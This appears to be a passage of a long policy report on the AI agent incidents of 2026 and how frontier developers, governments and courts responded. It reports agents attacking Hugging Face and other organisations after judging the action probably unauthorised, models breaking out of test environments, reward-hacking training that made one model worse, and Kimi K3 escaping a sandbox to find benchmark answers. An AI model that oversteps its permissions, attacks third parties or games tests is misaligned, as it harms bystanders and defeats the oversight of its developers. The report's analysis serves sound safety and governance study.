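OpenAI's follow-up tests partly support this view. Adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

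The other view is that the models were misaligned and the faulty set-ups merely gave them an opportunity. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but continued anyway, while others withdrew for that reason. One of METR's investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and possibly the last.

Rerunning an incident with one thing changed can help distinguish these explanations. If a model attacked a real company only because a bad set-up misled it, correcting the set-up should stop the attack. Anthropic restarted its models from points in the recorded incidents and altered the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 carried on much as before when given stronger evidence that its target was real, and stopped only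 when the proof was unambiguous.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After these experiments, it concluded that misalignment had contributed and that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The October cases also fit this explanation, because Claude disobeyed an explicit instruction on websites it was supposed to visit.

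The two explanations can both be true. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. The model then broke out of simulated test environments and attacked simulated companies, behaving worse than it had before that training. Careless engineering can therefore produce a misaligned model, and fixing the test environment won't fix the model.

Future evidence should include blocked attempts as well as successful intrusions. If bad set-ups are the main cause, attempts should become rare once developers correct them and give clear instructions. If misalignment is the main cause, better isolation will reduce intrusions, but monitors will keep catching attempts.

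### What developers can learn from one another

Most of the harm fell on organisations that had no part in the tests. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares this to a new aircraft crashing on bystanders during a test flight. Similar failures occurred at several companies, so Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access.

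Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, which shows how useful a report can be. To help other developers, it needs to include:

- **The conditions.** Readers need to know the model's task, tools and instructions, and which safeguards were off. OpenAI disclosed that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Others can check their own tests for impossible tasks.
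- **The timeline.** It should cover missed warnings and the delay before anyone told the victims.
- **The cause, with evidence.** Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis.
- **The limits of the search.** Readers can't interpret a count of incidents without knowing how many records the company examined and what its monitors might miss.
- **The repair.** The report should say what changed and whether the change would have stopped the incident.

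In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a system that lets any employee flag unexpected model behaviour for investigation. According to Gulf News's *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases needing slightly more work within 12. Complex cases, which may include the most serious ones, have no deadline. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI said the industry had no common standard for such reports.

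Companies may withhold reports of AI misbehaviour because disclosure can damage their reputation, while a rival that never searches its records has nothing to disclose. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a disused German wiki but chose not to make this public. The company later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. METR admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its editing decisions, though it stands by its findings.

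Security is another reason, since a detailed account of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. A company can address this by telling the affected organisations first and publishing the details after the repair. It may also want to protect trade secrets. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited how much of its agents' raw reasoning METR could quote.

A frank report can also become evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution. Australia's review of the Medicare incident recommended considering mandatory reporting deadlines and criminal-law reform for serious misconduct. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), it also recommended exploring limits on how the authorities could use what companies disclose. The government accepted these recommendations in November, but didn't mention such limits when it announced a planned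 law on frontier AI.

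## How frontier developers coordinate with each other

A company that won't publish a safety problem may still tell its rivals about it in private. By December 2026, the large American developers had a forum for doing this, a plan for a body to set common standards, and a joint commitment signed at the White House. None of these yet lets anyone punish a company that breaks a commitment, but some involve more definite promises than others.

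### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry group, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the forum in July 2026. That description leaves out the Chinese developers.

In 2025 the members agreed to share information about flaws in their models and safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If one company finds a prompt that gets dangerous answers from its model, the others can check whether it works on theirs. Each member still decides what to build and release.

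The members share this information confidentially, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the sharing has prevented. The 2026 incidents suggest that the arrangement has limits, because members can report only what they have noticed and understood. Anthropic and OpenAI both belonged to the forum, yet it was OpenAI's public announcement of the Hugging Face attack that led Anthropic to search its own records.

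### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for pacing, or limiting how fast AI capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack made him fear a similar group of agents could take over the internet in six to 12 months with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

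Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument therefore depends on companies spending the extra time on alignment, though he does not want them to stop training models.

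Amodei proposes starting with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have ongoing access to a developer's models and staff, much as an employee would. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

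The evaluators matter to the other two steps because, without them, nobody could tell whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace. They would also see models that a company never releases. METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI only after the Hugging Face attack. A resident team might have noticed the warning signs and pressed managers to act.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to Amodei, it had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. He now wants a law requiring them at every frontier developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei's call that day.

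Later that month, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. Outsiders would find it hard to check such a promise. They can count a company's releases, but the company could release fewer models while its research and internal models advance as fast as before.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also been negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Each would let the other send requests to its commercial models to look for weaknesses, and neither would keep the other's data. If signed, it would be the only promise the companies have made to one another that a court could enforce. But it would cover only commercial models, so it would not catch a dangerous model still in training or internal use.

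Voluntary access can also end whenever a company chooses. In September, the month Amodei published his plan, Anthropic decided not to let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Fladgate describes this as a first for a major model.

### A self-regulator for AI

The plan for a standards body began with a proposal Hassabis published in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA.

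Hassabis's version would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception. Most of its board members would be independent. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The rules would cover all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, but would exempt startups and academic systems.

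The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal. TechCentral reports that Amodei agreed with its direction but preferred a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). The companies had wanted federal oversight, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies then decided to continue without the government.

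The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. In late September it was still a plan. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They were still considering candidates for chief executive and had not set out its enforcement powers.

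Without government backing, the new body would lack much of FINRA's power. A brokerage that FINRA expels generally can't keep serving the public, but an AI company that left a private standards body could still sell its models. The standards might still matter if large customers, insurers or cloud companies refused to deal with developers that ignored them.

Britain's AISI has offered to help with the same task. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it warns that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices used to oversee it, and that risks now appear earlier, during development. It wants to work out better practices with companies rather than impose requirements itself, and those practices could later become formal standards.

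### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general. The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI (part of SpaceX), and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

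The text is one page long, and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of it. Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
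- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal and external teams, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* points out that it is not legally enforceable. It contains no penalties, and the signers accept only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time".

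The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
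| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim only) |

The White House statement, quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, says the companies "will aim" to hold the board meetings by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies are due to hire the auditors a month before the internal standards have to exist, and possibly before a Standards Authority exists to certify them.

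The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a weak control could pass if it works as designed. The Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so companies' results will be hard to compare. None of the four layers limits how fast a company develops its models.

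Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Londono (2026) also broadly welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, as a path towards self-regulation that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. An outside auditor and a board committee would be real changes for any company that had neither. The first useful evidence will be whether the companies meet the December deadline and let the auditors publish their findings.

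### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. A company may slow down on its own for almost any reason, but an agreement with its rivals to slow down together can look like a cartel, in which competitors limit supply so that customers pay more or get less.

Suppose four companies each plan to release a major new model every three months, then agree to release one every six months instead. A subscriber paying $20 a month still pays $240 a year but gets two major upgrades instead of four. The companies spend less on development, and none of them loses customers to a faster rival. Unless the delay also makes the models safer, subscribers are just as badly off whether the companies' motive was safety or profit.

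A good motive may not be enough to defend an agreement between competitors under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard the case of a professional society that had stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. Courts are usually more sympathetic to common safety standards that leave companies free to compete. A shared test for dangerous capabilities therefore carries less legal risk than an agreement to limit how fast companies develop AI.

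On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other leaders publicly agreed with it. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

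Plaintiffs in an antitrust case will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Vague public statements by several executives in favour of a slower pace are weaker evidence than a private deal with dates and limits, but they would also do little for safety. To slow development effectively, the companies would need to agree on definite limits and check that everyone kept to them, which would strengthen the case against them. Cartels tend to collapse because members secretly cheat, so evaluators who catch cheating on a safety agreement would also be useful to a cartel.

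Amodei foresaw the problem and wrote that the government could help by mediating between the companies, or at least by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. Within days of Amodei's essay, he gave his personal view that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Regulation could keep new competitors out, and an exemption would let the existing ones stop competing with each other. Ferguson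 later called this combination "moat-digging". He is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the Accord's deadlines with the companies.

OpenAI says it doesn't need a waiver. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said it had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. In a reply quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't have to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting.

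Officials from both parties have also taken the view that antitrust law leaves room for developers to work together on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has invited any frontier developer with a concern to meet him, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

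Amodei and OpenAI disagree less than these statements imply, because they are partly discussing different things. In a 2014 policy statement, the two antitrust agencies reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks, such as signs of an intrusion and ways to block it. The reassurance did not cover sensitive business information such as prices, output and strategic plans. According to Mondaq's analysis, the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. OpenAI can probably discuss a new way around safeguards without a waiver, but Amodei's speed limits are legally much riskier.

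Even if the FTC and the Justice Department promised not to sue, subscribers still could, as they have already done. Congress could block such suits by passing an antitrust exemption. Government supervision might also help, since courts have sometimes exempted stock exchange rules from antitrust law because a government agency oversees them. The Standards Authority lost that possible protection when the companies decided to go ahead without the government.

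The Accord doesn't remove the risk either. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the signers' regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking lawyers and economists whether an agreed slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

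### Can the companies police themselves?

Zuckerberg doubts that the companies need to coordinate their pace, arguing that each already has strong incentives to move at a safe speed. A developer whose agents attack somebody can lose customers and face lawsuits, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without any agreement that required it to. Huang also holds each company responsible for safety. Fladgate reports that Huang opposes new regulation but thinks a laboratory that can't contain its experiments should shut down.

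Outsiders bore most of the harm from the incidents of 2026, which is a reason not to rely on those incentives alone. Senior employees at several leading developers also described pressure in the other direction, signing a statement in July 2026 that referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for failures that customers would notice and punish than for a small chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone.

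Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, worries instead that the large companies will coordinate too well. He sees the waiver plan as one of several attempts by established companies to shape the rules in their favour. He argues that if AI is as important as they say, a small group with shared commercial interests should not write its rules. Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has a commercial interest too, but the FTC chairman raised much the same objection.

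Hassabis's exemption for startups partly answers Gomez, because a startup would not have to pay for tests designed for the largest models. But a successful startup would eventually lose the exemption, and complying would then take a larger share of its revenue than of its established rivals' revenue. Testing and auditing that cost $5 million a year, for example, would take 5% of the revenue of a company with $100 million, but only 0.05% for a company with $10 billion. Hassabis also expects companies to value the prestige of being tested. Customers might then avoid a smaller company because its models had not been tested, even if they posed no special danger.

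Other critics object to the lack of public authority. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg has criticised it too, according to Stan. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. They still want developers to discuss safety but don't trust them to decide the terms, and they propose a way to structure the talks until the government takes the lead.

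Evaluators may also lack independence. A bank can't dismiss a government supervisor, but an AI company can usually choose its evaluator, limit what the evaluator sees and end the arrangement. METR, which Amodei names as an example of an embedded evaluator, worked under limits of this kind when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

An AI evaluator that relied on one developer for most of its income would have a financial conflict of interest. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict when it audited the energy company Enron. In the year before Enron collapsed, Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. AI developers could reduce the conflict by paying into a common fund, letting another body choose the evaluators, and giving up the right to block their findings. The planned Standards Authority could do some of this, but it would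 be judging the companies that founded it.

Embedded evaluators would still be better than a company judging itself in private. They can notice a missed warning or a broken promise even without the power to stop a release. Outsiders should trust a favourable report more if the evaluator could have published an unfavourable one.

### Developers and users outside the agreements

Only six companies signed the Accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. The text refers to every company "training and deploying frontier models", and Crowell & Moring point out that far more companies deploy such models than train them. It isn't clear whether the companies that haven't signed will adopt the Accord's controls. A frontier developer can set some conditions in its contracts with startups that use its hosted models,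 and cut off those that break them.

Developers could also make hosted models harder to misuse by sharing what they learn about attackers. The reseller that sent refused biology requests to a competitor's model exploited a gap between the two companies' safeguards, which a warning from one to the other might have closed. Under antitrust law, it is probably safer for companies to share the evidence and decide separately whom to refuse, since an agreement to refuse the same customers could look like an illegal boycott.

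Such warnings don't help once a criminal or hobbyist is running a downloaded model. The forum's members can only influence which models become available to download later, by withholding dangerous weights and making their models harder to copy.

Chinese developers are outside all these arrangements, and they publish the best open-weight models. Hassabis wants his standards to apply to them, but he hasn't explained how an American body could make them submit their models. Some of them also reject the idea behind his proposal. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, argues that security comes from broad access to AI rather than from barriers.

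A slowdown among American companies could therefore either narrow the gap or delay everyone. Suppose open-weight developers are four months behind and the frontier companies halve their pace. If the open-weight developers kept their pace, they would catch up in eight months, and the most capable models would then come from companies that had not agreed to slow down. But if they rely on the leaders' published methods and on distilling the answers of the leaders' models, they would slow down too, and small actors would get each new capability later.

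## Open-weight models, which cannot be recalled

An agreement among American companies to slow down would not affect models that people have already downloaded. A developer that hosts its model can still act after something goes wrong. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI trained its Astra model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

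Moonshot AI could not do the same with Kimi K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model drew scrutiny in August for escaping a closed test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. By then, anyone could download the weights, and Moonshot had no way to update, monitor or withdraw the copies. Further training can also remove their safeguards.

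A closed model's test score can therefore overstate what an ordinary customer could do with it, while an open-weight model's score is closer to what an attacker would get. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' AI institutes compared K3's hacking ability with that of American closed models that had their outer safeguards switched off. TechInformed points out that the public versions keep those safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

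### What a developer can do before release

The most durable measure may be to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since an attacker can't recover facts that a model never learned. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, in which the American AI company explains how it released its Inkling models, suggests that this should work well in biology. Much of the dangerous knowledge in that field is specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents. The company cites 2025 work by O'Brien and colleagues, in which filtering such documents out of pre-training data lowered scores on tests of harmful capabilities and left unrelated abilities intact.

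Thinking Machines still treats filtering as an open research question. A capable model might work out what the filter removed, and the line between dangerous and ordinary knowledge is often unclear. A user could also give the model the missing documents or let it search for them.

A developer can also try to train a model so that later attempts to modify it fail. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives this idea its lowest grade for technical readiness, meaning that not even a working prototype exists. Britain's AI Security Institute similarly judged in 2025 that current methods were insufficient, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

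If safeguards won't last, the developer needs to know what the model could do without them. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers made a version as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and gave it tools such as a web browser. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* that even this version was weaker overall than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the "High" capability level in the company's safety policy. In biology, the modified gpt-oss matched or slightly exceeded the best open-weight models of the time. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

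Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found them no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. This test was milder than OpenAI's, which also trained its model in dangerous skills, so a determined attacker might get more out of Inkling than Thinking Machines did. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release and found no capabilities that would meaningfully add to the existing risk.

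Even a thorough test can't cover the tools and techniques attackers will have in a few years, when they will still have the weights. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Staged release gives a developer time to find problems before it commits to publishing a model's weights. Thinking Machines proposes starting with hosted access for a small group, including people who defend computer systems, and then opening a monitored service to the public. The company would publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. In practice, these stages have been short. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. By October, the same model had turned Firefox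 security fixes into working attacks.

Two weeks is enough time to test a model and warn people about it, but many organisations need longer to repair their software. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service for 12 days before it published the weights. On the first day of the service, it promised a date for publishing them, which would have made it awkward to hold them back if users had found something alarming.

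Finally, a developer can keep its most powerful models private, which needs no new technology. Barnett and colleagues consider limits on open release essential to most plans for halting dangerous AI development, because models may be impossible to control once they have spread. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies recognise restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to do so. A limit based on size alone would work badly, because models of similar size can differ greatly in what they can do. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro both have about 2.8 trillion parameters, but K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking.

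### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI compared versions of K3.1 Pro trained with and without cyberattack material, which makes the model an unusually direct test of filtering. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in post-training. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

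Moonshot then tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, a model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

Filtering therefore doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model scored almost 48 points higher than K3, compared with 57 points for the unfiltered one, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase. That might make little difference to an attacker who needs just one flaw to work. If an attacker had three flaws to try, and the test's success rates applied to each independently, at least one attack would succeed 99.3% of the time with the filtered model (1 − 0.19³)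 and 99.9% with the unfiltered one (1 − 0.095³).

Filtering may not always be this weak. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, a finished model, so whatever K3 had learned about security in pre-training presumably remained. Writing exploits also takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills. Filtering may work better in biology, where general reasoning is a poorer substitute for specific facts.

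Filtering also didn't stop K3.1 Pro from catching up with earlier closed models. In the joint government test in July, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. About three months later, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7%, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). The comparison is approximate because the two tests may have used different settings. By then the closed models had also improved, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 91% and GPT-6 Astra at 100%.

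### The case for openness

Moonshot argues that open weights help defenders too, including people who maintain old software that rarely gets a security review. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, some security experts and developers similarly wanted every defender to have the model, not only the partners Anthropic had chosen (Fortune, 2026). A small hospital or a volunteer software project is unlikely to be chosen.

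Defenders can also adapt an open-weight model to their own needs. According to Thinking Machines, the winning team in an American government competition fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. A hosted model may refuse such work, because a defender's request can look much like an attacker's. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attack.

Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. Thinking Machines says researchers could discover how shallow trained refusals are only by studying open weights directly. Outsiders can also examine the assumptions and biases a developer has built into a model, and correct them in their own copies. Customers of a hosted model mostly see its answers, and the company can change the model without their consent.

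Open weights also give the leading companies more competition. Any company with enough chips can offer K3.1 Pro to customers, with some limits. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot's licence requires a separate agreement for companies that earn more than $20 million a year and sell the model as a service. Without such models, a few companies could decide who gets advanced AI and on what terms. Fortune made this point about Mythos Preview, since Anthropic alone was effectively choosing who could use one of the most advanced hacking tools ever developed.

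Without open weights, most countries would depend on foreign companies for AI. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud data centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. A country that can't train a large model can still download a small one, adapt it to its own language and laws, and run it on ordinary servers. Nobody abroad can then switch it off or read the data. The country is still only partly independent, because it relies on somebody else to train the next model.

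Gomes argues that restricting open weights can undermine the safety it is meant to protect. If governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western regulation, where nobody can audit what they do. He points to a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, and to a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using banned AI tools. He would prefer to allow wide access and build safeguards into the chips that run the models.

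This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions make the world less safe. An employee who uses a banned chatbot to write a report is not a would-be attacker, and a restriction can still help if those who evade it end up with weaker models. Gomes's argument is strongest against broad limits on models that people can easily replace. It is much weaker against limits on a model with a dangerous ability that no downloadable model yet has, because people who want that ability have no unofficial copy to use.

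### When one developer releases anyway

That exception lasts only until someone releases an open-weight model with that ability. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for release decisions in 2025, so one developer could still release such a model even if all the others held back, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, for example, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test. If Moonshot had filtered K3.1 Pro much more strictly and brought its score down to K3's 33%, the model might have lost useful coding ability, and an attacker could still have downloaded V4.1-Flash.

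Restrictions by closed developers only delay the same problem, because open-weight models catch up. Import AI (2026) quotes an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. When Anthropic or OpenAI restricts a hacking tool, this therefore gives defenders some months to prepare. In August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with nearly the best hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

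A release makes further restraint pointless only for the capability it spreads. Publishing a model that is good at hacking doesn't give anyone a model that is good at designing biological viruses. The cost of running a model also limits who can use it. K3.1 Pro, like K3, is far too large for a home computer, so if a developer later made a small model with the same hacking skills, withholding it would still keep those skills from many garage-scale actors.

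Each developer may conclude that withholding its model's weights is futile because a rival will publish its own anyway. If they all reason this way, they will all publish. Few companies are both able to train a model near the frontier and willing to give it away, so an agreement to hold back would need few members. But nearly all of these companies would have to join, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai compete with one another.

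### Marginal risk

Supporters and critics of a release both appeal to its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with other tools. Estimates of that risk depend on the baseline, and Zhang notes that a common baseline is often hard to establish. K3.1 Pro's 81% result on Moonshot's test looks harmless or alarming depending on which earlier open-weight model it is compared with.

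| Baseline | Baseline score | Difference for K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 23.9 points higher |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |

Moonshot prefers to compare its model with closed ones. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company as aiming not to extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", and Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This baseline is too generous because attackers can usually reach a closed model only through its provider's safeguards, so an equally capable model that they can download adds to what they can do. The baseline also becomes looser whenever a closed developer releases a better model.

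OpenAI and Thinking Machines compared their models mainly with other open-weight ones, which is a fairer measure of what an attacker gains. But small increases accumulate. Suppose developers agree that a new model may raise an attacker's chance of success by at most half a percentage point over the best model already available for download. If that chance starts at 1%, it could reach 6% after ten releases, each of which passed the test. Thinking Machines accepts that matching existing models is not enough. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

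A fixed ceiling on dangerous capability would prevent this gradual rise. OpenAI used one alongside its comparison when it checked gpt-oss against the "High" level in its policy. But if only some developers respect a ceiling, the first release above it still gives everyone the capability. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published models that solve more than 80% of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking test, so a low ceiling for hacking would now come too late. Developers may still have time to agree on one for biology.

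## National laws, and the startups that fall below their thresholds

A law can bind developers that would not join a voluntary agreement, but legislators have to decide whom it covers. Most frontier AI laws and bills apply to only a few of the largest companies. This spares thousands of small firms a lot of paperwork, but it leaves most startups and individuals with few duties specific to AI safety.

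### How a law decides whom it covers

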